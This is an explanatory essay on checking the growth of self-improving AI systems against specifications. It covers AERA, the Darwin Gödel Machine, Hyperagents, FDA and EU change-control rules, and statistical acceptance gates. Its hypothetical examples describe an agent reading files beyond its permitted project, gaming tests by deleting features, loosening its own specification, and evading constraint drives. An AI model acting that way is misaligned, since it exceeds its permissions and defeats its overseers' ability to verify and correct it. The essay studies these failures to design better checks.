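# Checking the growth of self-improving AI systems against a specification

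## What growth, evaluation loops and specifications are

A self-improving AI system is one that, as it runs, changes the parts of itself that determine how well it performs later: its code, its memory, its training procedure, or its weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Unlike an ordinary program, it can start to behave differently without a programmer editing it, so anyone who relies on it needs some way to tell whether it is still the system they wanted after many changes.

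In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (2009), Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, set out two requirements for self-improving systems. He held that any extension of what a system can do "requires an evaluation feedback loop", whether the extension is more complex inference, a more general skill or better performance on one task. He argued that growth pushes a system away from its settled state and that only feedback keeps it from collapsing. His other requirement was that a system meant to grow according to a specification must have built-in means of comparing its own state across days, months and years, and of verifying that its growth conforms to the specification.

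The evaluation loop checks one change at a time and needs only some measure of "better". The long comparison checks the combined result of all the changes against a statement of what they were supposed to achieve. A system that is allowed to grow in any direction does not need this comparison.

The claim that improvement requires an evaluation loop makes more sense as a claim about reliable improvement than about all improvement. A lucky edit improves a program even if nobody measures the result, but without measurement, harmful edits stay in the system too.

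### Why the checks had to be built in

Thórisson came to these requirements after close to two decades of building AI systems by hand. He and his colleagues had worked on software that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, and on an artificial radio host that learned to avoid interrupting people. Some of their systems had more than 80 modules. Programmers fixed each module's inputs and outputs in advance, so no module could expand its own function and the arrangement of modules could not grow. His own design method made such systems easier to extend, but he judged the gain "at best linear" and found the interactions between parts harder to follow as the systems got bigger. He later told Muehlhauser, in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, that he had tried to extend the method further but found no way to do it.

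He called the hand-built approach constructionist and proposed replacing it with a "constructivist" one. Programmers would write only a seed, a small amount of starting code with some top-level goals, and the rest of the system would grow as the seed interacted with a complex environment.

People who build a system by hand also test its parts and remember what earlier versions were like. Without them, someone or something else has to do this. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Thórisson listed the jobs that an autonomous system would have to take over from its designers: choosing worthwhile tasks, defining their inputs and outputs, training for a new task, and eventually evaluating and improving its own methods for doing all this. It would have to inspect its own operation to monitor its progress.

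Thórisson's "built-in" requirement depends on his aim of doing without the engineers. Someone content to keep engineers in the process can agree that a growing system needs comparison across months and years, but deny that the system must do the comparing itself. Thórisson also had no mature self-constructing system on which to try the idea. He drew his requirements from the failings of hand-built systems and from comparison with natural minds, and no experiment in the 2009 paper tests them.

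Three years later, Thórisson (2012) published a longer version of the argument in *A New Constructivist AI*. He repeated both requirements almost word for word and conceded that pure constructivist systems did not yet exist in practice. His new material on evaluation describes a system that writes new programs to cope with new situations, perhaps tries them in simulation first, and compares them by the results they achieve. He thought that the evaluation itself might have to be learnable, since the system should organise itself as far as possible. He also considered the system's evaluation of its own thinking as important as feedback from the outside world, because the system needs such self-evaluation to learn how to learn.

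A learnable evaluation makes it hard to compare a system's performance over long periods. If the measure of "better" changes between January and June, a higher score in June may mean a better system or a more lenient measure. Something has to stay fixed, and the natural candidate is the specification. In a footnote from 2009, Thórisson suggested that a specification could be small or medium-sized compared with the system that grows from it, and that it could either evolve, as DNA did, or come from programmers. In *Bounded Seed-AGI* (2014), he and his colleagues chose the second option. Their prototype, AERA, was to keep improving itself "within the boundaries imposed by its designers", according to the abstract reprinted in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*.

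### One change on its way round the loop

This section explains its terms using a hypothetical coding agent that repairs bugs in software projects. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model that let it act as well as answer. One of the tools searches a project's files for a keyword and returns every matching line. On big projects, the model gets thousands of lines back and loses track of its task.

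The agent has permission to edit its own tools, and it writes a new search tool that ranks the matches and returns only the best twenty. The agent is acting as the proposer, the part of the loop that generates candidate changes, and has not yet improved anything.

Next the evaluator, the part that measures a candidate, runs the agent with the new tool on 200 repair tasks. It compares the result with the baseline, which is the agent with the old tool. The old version repaired 112 of the bugs and the new one repairs 121. The net gain is nine because the new version repairs 17 bugs that the old one could not, but has eight regressions, which are bugs that the old version repaired and the new one does not.

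The next step is the gate, the rule for accepting or rejecting a candidate based on its measurements. Suppose the gate accepts any candidate that repairs more bugs than the baseline and takes at most 1% longer. The new tool passes, so it replaces the old one, and the changed agent becomes the baseline for the next proposal.

An evaluation loop is this cycle of proposing a change, measuring its effect, and keeping, altering or undoing it. The evaluator can be a set of test tasks, a person, a proof checker, or a second language model acting as judge. If the measurements are sound, the loop produces growth, which is a lasting gain in skills, in the range of tasks covered, or in the capacity to reason. Repairing a single bug well doesn't count as growth, but building a better search tool does, because the agent uses the tool on every later job.

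A specification states which growth is wanted, allowed or forbidden, independently of any single change. Suppose the agent's owners specify that it should get better at repairing bugs, must not read files outside its current project, and should not become much slower.

The new search tool may already violate the second term. Perhaps it finds matches quickly because it indexes the whole disk, including other people's projects. The evaluator counts repaired bugs, and the gate uses only that count and the running time, so the change passes. A careful engineer would close that particular hole by adding a check on file access.

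Speed is harder to check because the gate lets every accepted change slow the agent by up to 1%. After forty changes at that limit, the agent takes about 49% longer to run than it did at the start (1.01^40 ≈ 1.49), even though no comparison with the previous version showed a slowdown of more than 1%. Drift is a departure from the specification that builds up over many changes in this way. To find it, someone has to compare the current agent with the version from forty changes earlier, as Thórisson's comparison across days, months and years would do.

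### What present systems change, and who checks the change

Thórisson was describing machines that nobody had built, but the search-tool example is close to what researchers now do routinely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them along two axes, what the system improves and who validates the improvement. It distinguishes four kinds of target on the first axis.

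| What the system improves | What changes, and how long the change lasts | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in deployment | Outputs, for one task; weights adjusted on the job, for a session; scaffold, skills and memory, indefinitely | 393 |
| Its policy, through training | Weights, updated with data, rewards or teaching signals that the system generates itself; the change persists | 340 |
| Its evaluator | The judges, verifiers, reward models and scoring guides that define "better" for the other kinds | 318 |
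| The research process | Hypotheses, experiments and algorithms; the gains build up across systems, not within one | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The top row of the table includes some methods that fit the definition of growth and some that don't. When a model drafts, criticises and revises an answer, the answer improves, but the model starts the next task no more able than before. Storing a new skill or rewriting a tool counts as growth because it changes what the model will do later.

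The counts are only a rough guide to the field. Chen and colleagues added 379 of the papers in a second search, which targeted areas their first had covered thinly, including work on evaluators. They estimate that about one in seven of the added papers is off topic. One annotator sorted the papers, mostly by keyword rules. The survey covers AI companies' internal work only where the companies have published it, and Chen and colleagues expect it to miss especially the most advanced work.

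The survey's other axis has three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a test run or a reward model, validates changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the third, called a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the surveyed work uses the second arrangement, and so does the invented coding agent if its owners look over the results before they release a new version. Closed loops are rare for every kind of target. Chen and colleagues attach most importance to closed loops in which the system rewrites its own evaluator. They see this as the point where bounded self-refinement, which has a fixed outside evaluator, starts to become open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the criteria of improvement also change. The learnable evaluation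 that Thórisson contemplated in 2012 would fall on the open-ended side.

The systems that Chen and colleagues collect are weak evidence for Thórisson's claim that every extension of a skill needs an evaluation loop, because they all have an evaluator by definition. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as producing a better version, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". More informative is a finding they cite by Huang and colleagues, that language models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. By 2026 almost every new system for revising outputs tied its self-criticism to something external, such as running the code, looking facts up or calling a logical solver. The models that failed had a loop of a kind but no trustworthy signal inside it, which supports a stricter requirement than Thórisson's, that the loop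 must include such a signal. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns correcting single answers and not lasting changes to a system.

Much less matches his demand for comparison over long periods. Chen and colleagues point out that they classify by the part that changes, not by the system's history. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research method therefore fills three cells of their grid, and nothing marks these as stages in a single development. They consider this an omission, but leave it as an open problem because they know of no measurement in the 1,250 papers that could fill a third axis. They have in mind continuity of method, which is narrower than conformity to a specification, but both are harder to check without a measure of how one system develops.

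### Improvement, conformity and the choice of specification

Three questions about the coding agent are easy to confuse: whether it improved, whether it stayed within the specification, and whether the specification is a good one.

Answering the first question requires a baseline and an evaluator. For the search tool, the answer appears to be yes, with 121 repairs against a baseline of 112. This is still an inference, because the count on 200 chosen tasks is a proxy score, which is what the evaluator can measure. The owners care about the true score, which is how well the agent repairs the bugs they will bring to it next year.

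Whether the agent improved is a separate question from whether it stayed within the specification. An agent that repairs more bugs by indexing the whole disk has improved, but it has violated a specification that limits its file access. If the specification only forbids certain actions, an agent can conform to it while repairing fewer bugs every month. To check conformance, the owners need the specification, evidence about everything it covers (file access as well as repaired bugs), and enough of a record of earlier versions to detect drift.

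Suppose the agent learns to "repair" a crashing feature by deleting it. The tests check only for crashes, and the owners never thought to forbid deleting features. The repair count goes up, the agent reads no forbidden files and it runs as fast as ever. The agent passes every check against the specification because the fault is in the specification itself. More frequent or more exact checks would not reveal this fault, so the owners would have to notice for themselves that they had asked for the wrong thing.

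Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain why people still set the direction of AI research. Part of the difficulty is verification, which better evaluators would ease. The other part is the earlier step of choosing what deserves evaluation. Both axes of their survey take the objective as given, so the grid doesn't cover whether the objective is still the right one. Thórisson also took the specification as given. He wanted the system to verify its growth against the specification, and he was willing to let the specification come from evolution, a process in which nobody asks whether it is a good one.

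## What a specification of growth can say

Thórisson wanted a growing system to verify its growth against a specification, but he never wrote one. To apply his requirement, we have to decide what kind of statement such a specification is and what evidence would show that a system had violated it.

An ordinary software specification describes one finished program, but a specification of growth has to cover a series of versions, because the route to a version can matter as much as the version itself. Suppose the bug-repairing agent goes from 112 repairs out of 200 to 160. If this takes six months, its owners can examine each step, but if it happens overnight, they have a new agent that nobody has examined. They might reasonably want to forbid the overnight route, even though both routes end with the same agent.

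If v₀ is the starting version of a system and vᵢ is the version after the i-th accepted change, the system's history after n changes is the sequence (v₀, v₁, …, vₙ). A specification is a set of permitted histories, and growth conforms to it so far if the actual history is in the set. Control engineers define goals similarly. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) cites a definition of a goal as "a constraint on the value history of a state variable over a time interval". The paper's own system, Holon, controls machinery that should switch to a new task on command, and its task specifications consist of goals to achieve and constraints to respect.

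In practice, owners write a specification as clauses that each rule out some histories, because nobody could list the permitted histories one by one. The specification permits every history that no clause rules out.

### Five kinds of clause

In the table, m(v) stands for some measurement of version v, such as the number of bugs it repairs or the time it takes.

| Clause | Condition | Example | What a check needs |
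|---|---|---|---|
| Target | m(v) ≥ g for the version in use at the deadline | Repair 150 of the 200 bugs by December | That one version |
| Floor | m(vᵢ) ≥ f for every i | Never repair fewer than 100 | Each version by itself |
| Ceiling | m(vᵢ) ≤ c for every i | Never take more than ten minutes per bug | Each version by itself |
| Invariant | part P of vᵢ is the same as in v₀, for every i | The code that restricts file access never changes | Each version, and a copy of the original part |
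| Rate limit | m(vᵢ) − m(vⱼ) ≤ r for any earlier vⱼ from the same week | Gain no more than ten repairs in a week | Dated measurements of many versions |

A floor on a total can hide losses, such as the eight regressions that came with the new search tool. Owners who want the agent to keep every skill it has gained must set a floor for each bug or type of bug, and the check then needs a record of what earlier versions could do.

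An invariant must also hold for every version of the agent, so comparing only the latest version with the original can miss a violation. If the agent switches off its file restrictions on Tuesday and restores them on Wednesday, a comparison on Thursday shows no difference. To verify that a part never changes, someone has to check every version or keep a log of changes that the agent cannot edit.

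Floors on skills are easier to verify than ceilings. An agent that repairs 120 bugs in a test has shown that it can repair at least 120. But if it fails to break into a test server, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Ceilings on running time or memory avoid this problem because a clock or counter measures these directly.

A target needs a deadline, because without one no record can show that the agent has missed it. The agent might still reach 150 repairs next year. Computer scientists call a requirement of this sort a liveness property. A requirement is a safety property if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. All five clauses in the table are safety properties, so a complete record with sound measurements will reveal any violation.

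The three terms the coding agent's owners set look incomplete against this list. "Get better at repairing bugs" is a target with no level and no date. The ban on reading files outside the project is a ceiling of zero. "Should not become much slower" is a ceiling on running time, but the owners have to specify which version to compare against. If they allow 10% more time than v₀ took, an agent that slows down by 1% with each change exceeds the ceiling at the tenth change.

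### AERA and its built-in limits

AERA, the prototype that Thórisson and his colleagues built after the 2009 paper, is a working example of some of these clauses. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes how it grows from a seed. The seed contains a few simple commands, such as moving a hand or grabbing an object, together with some hand-made knowledge and a set of drives.

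A drive is a top-level goal or constraint that comes from the programmer. Some drives, such as "keep operating successfully", don't correspond to anything the system can observe. The designers therefore add a rule that ties such a drive to something observable, for example a reward from the system's owner.

AERA stores the rest of its know-how in "models", which are tiny programs that each express one causal relation. A model might link grabbing a cube and moving the hand (the cause) to the cube being in a new place (the effect). When AERA observes the cause, it predicts the effect. When the effect matches a current goal, AERA adopts the cause as a sub-goal.

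Growth in AERA consists of adding and deleting models. When a prediction fails, or a goal comes about unexpectedly, AERA looks through its recent inputs for something that came shortly before the surprise and builds a new model from the pair. It then scores each model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

The extra 1 lowers scores most for models that have made few predictions. A model that was right on its only prediction scores 0.5, while one that was right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.89. If a model's score falls below a threshold, AERA takes it out of use but keeps scoring its predictions in the background, so the model can recover. If the score falls below a lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

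AERA's drives set its targets and, where a drive expresses a constraint, its limits. Under an explicit invariant, AERA also may not rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues ruled this out because a system that could rewrite that part might escape its designers' constraints.

It isn't clear how much this invariant protects. When AERA has more work than it can process, its design lets a supervising system, or AERA itself, lower the priority of some drives. The drives stay in place, but AERA may delay or cancel the sub-goals that come from them. A drive that is a constraint could therefore remain unchanged while the system stopped acting on it. The prototype did not use this facility in its experiments, but to make the invariant hold in practice, a designer would also have to freeze the priorities of the constraints, or at least set a minimum for them.

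AERA sets no minimum level for its skills. Its deletion threshold sets only a minimum reliability for each model, and a clean-up routine can also delete the models that have gone unused for longest, however reliable they are. The system could therefore lose a skill that it needs once a year. Nivel and colleagues also set no limit on how fast AERA can add models. They rely on the low starting score to keep a new model from changing the system's behaviour much before evidence for it builds up.

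The developers of S1, an AERA system, tested it on conversation. Two of them talked in a simulated videoconference, each moving an avatar through motion trackers. S1 received their movements, the recognised words and the pitch of their voices, and after watching them for a period it took over one of the two roles. In the easier experiment, one person asked the other to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. In the harder one, an interviewer asked questions about recycling bottles, cans and other objects. The developers used a vocabulary of 100 words and gave S1 no grammar.

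S1 watched the easier task for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns, and the harder one for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues found no errors when S1 later performed either task, in either role. S1 took turns at the right moments, put words in the right order, pointed at objects as it mentioned them, and picked out what "it" referred to. One of its drives was to please the interviewer, which the designers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question.

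This is good evidence that S1 reached its target on these tasks, with some reservations. The conversation partners were the system's own developers, and Nivel and colleagues judged the errors themselves from videos. For the harder task, the videos lasted tens of minutes per role. The human interviews ran at about 400 turns an hour. At that pace, half an hour contains about 200 turns, and even if none of them had an error, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

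There is less evidence about limits, though one was tested. The developers set a maximum length for the interview, and S1 saw a human interviewer interrupt as time ran out. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen before, and S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun. S1 therefore acted on a constraint within one conversation, but Nivel and colleagues did not test whether a system that keeps learning for months still stays within its constraints. Their statement that AERA improves itself within its designers' boundaries describes the design, and they acknowledged that they had not yet shown that the approach scales.

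### Changes that regulators accept in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device specify in advance how the device will change. Makers generally need a new submission to the FDA before they significantly change an authorised device, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. A maker can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with the original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission each time, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

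Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that marks suspicious spots on lung scans might permit retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set and keeps the same medical purpose. The 90% is a floor and the fixed purpose is an invariant. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the permitted changes, which is relevant both to whether the specification is good and to whether the program conforms to it.

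The FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. According to McDermott Will & Emery, the 2023 draft already covered changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that people make. The law firm Knobbe Martens says the guidance creates no enforceable duties. Congress authorized the plans in a 2022 statute.

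The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before going on the market, these systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn on the market, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system or its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

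For many high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the list of changes as the FDA does. The Act is in force, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Neither regime forbids a change just because the plan leaves it out. The maker of the lung program may still teach it to detect fractures, but needs a new review first. A specification can therefore sort histories into those it permits, those it forbids, and those that someone has to decide on.

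### Three hard cases

Suppose the coding agent, after months of reading comments in foreign projects, turns out to translate Portuguese well. Floors, ceilings, invariants and rate limits restrict only the quantities they name, so a specification made of them allows the new skill if no clause mentions translation. The owners could forbid every skill that isn't on a list, but then even a harmless new skill would violate the specification, and they would have to test for every skill the agent might have picked up. Having a person decide on unlisted changes, as the regulators do, seems more workable, though somebody still has to notice the new skill.

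Whether a skill is harmless can also depend on where the system works. In the easier experiment, S1 learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it. Its designers wanted an interviewer to do this. But Nivel and colleagues also had power grids in mind for AERA, and the designers of a grid controller might well not have written a clause about the system getting staff to do things.

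An agent that learns a permitted skill may also gain a forbidden one. Suppose the owners require their agent to repair at least 60% of the security flaws in a test set, but to succeed in no more than 5% of its attempts to break into computers. To repair a flaw, the agent has to find it and understand how an attacker would use it. If every version that reaches 60% on repairs also succeeds in 20% of break-ins, no history satisfies both clauses. Each clause looks sensible by itself, and the owners may learn of the conflict only after they have trained the agent and tested both skills.

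Improving the evaluator would not resolve this. The owners can lower the target or raise the ceiling. They can also limit the agent's access instead of its capabilities, or treat the ceiling as a trigger for stronger safeguards, as some AI developers do with their capability thresholds.

Steunebrink and colleagues claim that Holon can combine parts of its knowledge while preserving safety properties, such as staying out of a forbidden area of a factory floor. That is a plausible aim for properties the system can express as positions and movements. A limit on a skill is harder to preserve this way, because two harmless skills can combine into a dangerous one. Their short paper reports no experiments on either kind of property.

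The hardest case is a system that may revise its own specification. The coding agent might start with a floor of 100 repairs, then lower it to 90 in March and 80 in June. If it repaired 85 bugs in July, it would meet the current specification but violate the original one. If the agent can rewrite any clause at any time, its owners learn almost nothing from checking that it conforms to the latest version.

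One remedy is to let the system tighten its specification but never loosen it. The original specification then permits every history that a later one permits, so the original limits still hold. But the system can't correct a clause that was too strict or mistaken. If it may also loosen clauses, some rule has to determine when, and the system must not be able to change that rule. AERA's frozen motivation management is an attempt at such a rule. In Holon, the users can change goals and constraints at any time, which keeps the power to revise outside the system. A checker must then keep dated copies of both the specification and the system, because each version of the system has to meet the clauses in force at the time.

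### Whether anyone can specify open-ended growth

A more basic objection is that people want self-improving systems for situations they can't foresee, but a specification has to be written before those situations arise. Nivel and colleagues justify AERA by pointing to environments so complex that full specifications become intractable. A designer who could describe every skill the system will need would have much less use for a system that discovers skills itself.

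The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices built on generative AI, which can take open-ended inputs. *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) summarizes the agency's view that changes to a device's underlying model, prompts or safeguards can make it hard to confine the device to its intended use. A change control plan relies on a list of foreseeable changes, and such a device may change in ways the list doesn't cover.

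The usual reply is that designers can state limits and invariants even where they can't state targets. The owners of the coding agent can bar it from other people's files without knowing what it will learn. Nivel and colleagues take this approach with AERA, balancing its freedom with hard constraints, and call the result "bounded autonomy". The reply works best for clauses about things that exist at the start, including protected code, file access, running time and existing skills. It works less well for ceilings on new skills, because a ceiling needs a test, and nobody can write a test for a skill that nobody has thought of.

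Even an invariant can become weaker as the system around it grows. Suppose the wording of the rule "read no files outside the current project" stays the same, but the agent rewrites the function that decides which files belong to the project. The rule then allows the agent to read any file the new function includes. To prevent this, the owners would have to freeze that function too, along with anything else that gives the rule its meaning, and each part they freeze leaves the agent less room to improve.

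A specification that only sets limits also cannot require improvement. Thórisson wanted a system to grow "in a particular way", which requires some kind of target. AERA's drives suggest a compromise in which the specification sets a result and leaves the skills open. Its designers made a satisfied interviewer the goal and let S1 work out how to hold a conversation. But they had to define satisfaction as a "thank you" or another question, and a more capable system might find ways to get those responses without helping the interviewer.

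The FDA is considering a different compromise for generative devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper starts from the view that testing every input such a device might meet is impractical, and explores an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, according to *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026). Makers would first test a device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not policy or even draft guidance, and comments are due by 19 October 2026.

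If the FDA did this, it would in effect replace a list of permitted changes with minimum levels of general competence. A maker could repeat the same tests after any change, including an unplanned one. The tests would detect a device that had become worse at its job, but they could miss one that had started to give advice outside its intended use.

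## How a loop decides whether to keep one change

A specification covers a system's whole history, but an evaluation loop extends that history one change at a time. At each step the gate has to accept or reject a change on limited evidence, often a few dozen or a few hundred test tasks. Some gates test the change on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, before the system relies on it. Others accept it provisionally and rate it by how well it works in use.

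### Selection by benchmark

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe their coding agent, which rewrites its own code. They named it after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a system that changes itself only after proving the change is beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their loop relies on test results.

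A run begins with one agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can change its tools, its prompts and the way it organises its work. It can't change the model's weights or the procedure that stores and selects agents. Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The loop picks a parent from the archive, the store of agents kept so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
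2. The model reads the log of one of the parent's attempts at a task and describes a feature that would help.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code. The modified copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 test tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
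5. The child enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase.

This gate is much more lenient than the one in the search-tool example, because a child enters the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score matters later, when the loop chooses parents and when the researchers pick the best agent of the run. The best SWE-bench agent's line of descent includes two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents, so a gate that required improvement at every step would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

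After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the starting agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, and the full system outperformed both. In one, the starting agent wrote every modification, so the modifier never improved, and the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the loop kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change made later progress harder.

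Each evolved agent outscored the starting agent on a benchmark that had played no part in its selection. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The first result is good evidence of a general gain in coding skill, but the second could be luck, since it amounts to nine more solutions on 200 tasks.

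The prompt that tells the model how to diagnose failures is fixed and specific to coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of the loop editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program and can rewrite itself. The evaluator, the test data, the language model and the number of iterations stay fixed, partly to prevent the system from gaming its own evaluation. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in a preliminary experiment.

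That rule gives each agent in the archive a weight, and the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Here m is the mean score of the three best agents. If m is 0.46, an agent with a score of 0.50 and four children gets a weight of about 0.12, while an agent with a score of 0.30 and no children gets about 0.17. The loop is therefore more likely to build on the weaker agent, because it has not yet tried modifying that agent.

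Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times on two tasks outside coding. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The robot had to walk forward during development, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median scores on tests that the loop never used.

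| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The system learned less about papers than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half the decisions right. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted one was not statistically significant on either task. The experiment does support the claim that the loop needs both an archive and an editable meta agent, at least when it starts from such a basic program and runs for only 100 iterations.

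### How chance inflates the best score

Suppose that twenty candidates all have a true success rate of 40% and that each attempts 50 tasks. The average candidate solves 20, but individual scores vary by luck. The standard deviation, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 53%. This looks like a 13-point gain over a 40% baseline, although all twenty candidates are equally good. On 50 new tasks, the top scorer would solve 40% on average.

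More tasks reduce the problem. With 200 tasks per candidate, the best score would be about 46% or 47%. The inflation is also smaller when candidates attempt the same tasks and mostly succeed on the same ones, as modified versions of one agent often do.

In both self-modifying systems, most of the improvement on the selection tasks carried over to the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop used for selection, a gain of 24 points, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain of 16.5 points. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not easier for it, and selection noise probably explains part of the gap between the two gains. Hyperagents gained 20 points on the selection tasks and about 18 on the full benchmark. These comparisons are only a rough check because the full benchmark includes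 the 50 selection tasks.

Repeated testing causes a related problem. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the baseline. If a loop tests sixty such candidates, it accepts about three on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 95% (1 − 0.95^60).

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated what happens when none of a loop's proposals has any effect and the gate accepts every score above the current best. Each new score is as likely as any earlier one to be the highest so far, so the i-th score sets a record with probability 1/i. Over 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2. The final best score averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the first score, or about 17 points in the 50-task example. A chart of the run would look like steady progress.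 The calculation assumes independent errors, so it is a reference point for real loops, not a prediction.

The proposer can also learn the test. The prompt reprinted by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues shows that the Darwin Gödel Machine gives its diagnosing model the benchmark's private tests for the task the agent attempted. The model is told to propose a general improvement rather than a fix for that one task, but later candidates still depend on the test data, which violates the independence assumption of ordinary statistical tests.

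### What a stricter gate requires

A held-out test gives an unbiased estimate of the final agent's performance, provided nobody uses it to make choices. If the owners try five finalists on it and keep the best, they are using it for selection, and the best score is inflated too.

Running the same candidate several times averages out the randomness of its language model, but the 50 tasks may still happen to suit it. Rerunning the whole loop from the start shows whether the loop can produce a good agent again or the first run was lucky, but this is slow when a single run takes two weeks.

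Another remedy is to accept a candidate only if it beats the baseline by some minimum amount, called a margin. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, combine a margin with a cap on the learner's capacity, because a more flexible learner can more easily fit chance patterns in limited data. With a margin of ten bugs, the loop would have rejected the new search tool, which repaired nine more than the old one. But a margin also excludes small real improvements, which can add up to a large one.

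An error budget limits false acceptances over the whole run. The owners choose a total risk, such as a 5% chance of accepting even one change that isn't an improvement, and each test uses up part of it. Wu, Yin and colleagues built a gate of this kind in *SGM* (2025). They point out that a gate can meet the limit by rejecting everything, so it's also necessary to measure how many good changes it accepts and how many resources the testing uses.

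*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the error budget to a loop that keeps reusing the same test set. Its gate, REUSE, compares each candidate with the current version on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where the results differ. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning each of these is at most one half. The new search tool won 17 and lost 8. A fair coin has a 5.4% chance of giving 17 or more heads in 25 tosses, so the tool narrowly fails even an ordinary test at the 5% level.

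REUSE is stricter. The proposer learns only whether the gate accepted a candidate, and never sees scores or failed test tasks. Later candidates can therefore depend on the test set only through the record of past decisions. Sun and colleagues count all the records that could have arisen and divide the budget among them. With one candidate per round, a total risk α and p earlier acceptances, the allowance in round t is:

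allowance = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p acceptances could have been spread across the earlier rounds. When a round has several candidates, REUSE divides the allowance further. The allowances for all possible records add up to at most α, so with α = 5% there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement.

In the first round, the allowance is 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. REUSE uses part of it to estimate the size of the gain. If half goes to the test itself, the search tool would need to win 20 of the 25 tasks. In round ten, after two acceptances, the allowance is about one in a million, and the tool would need to win all 25.

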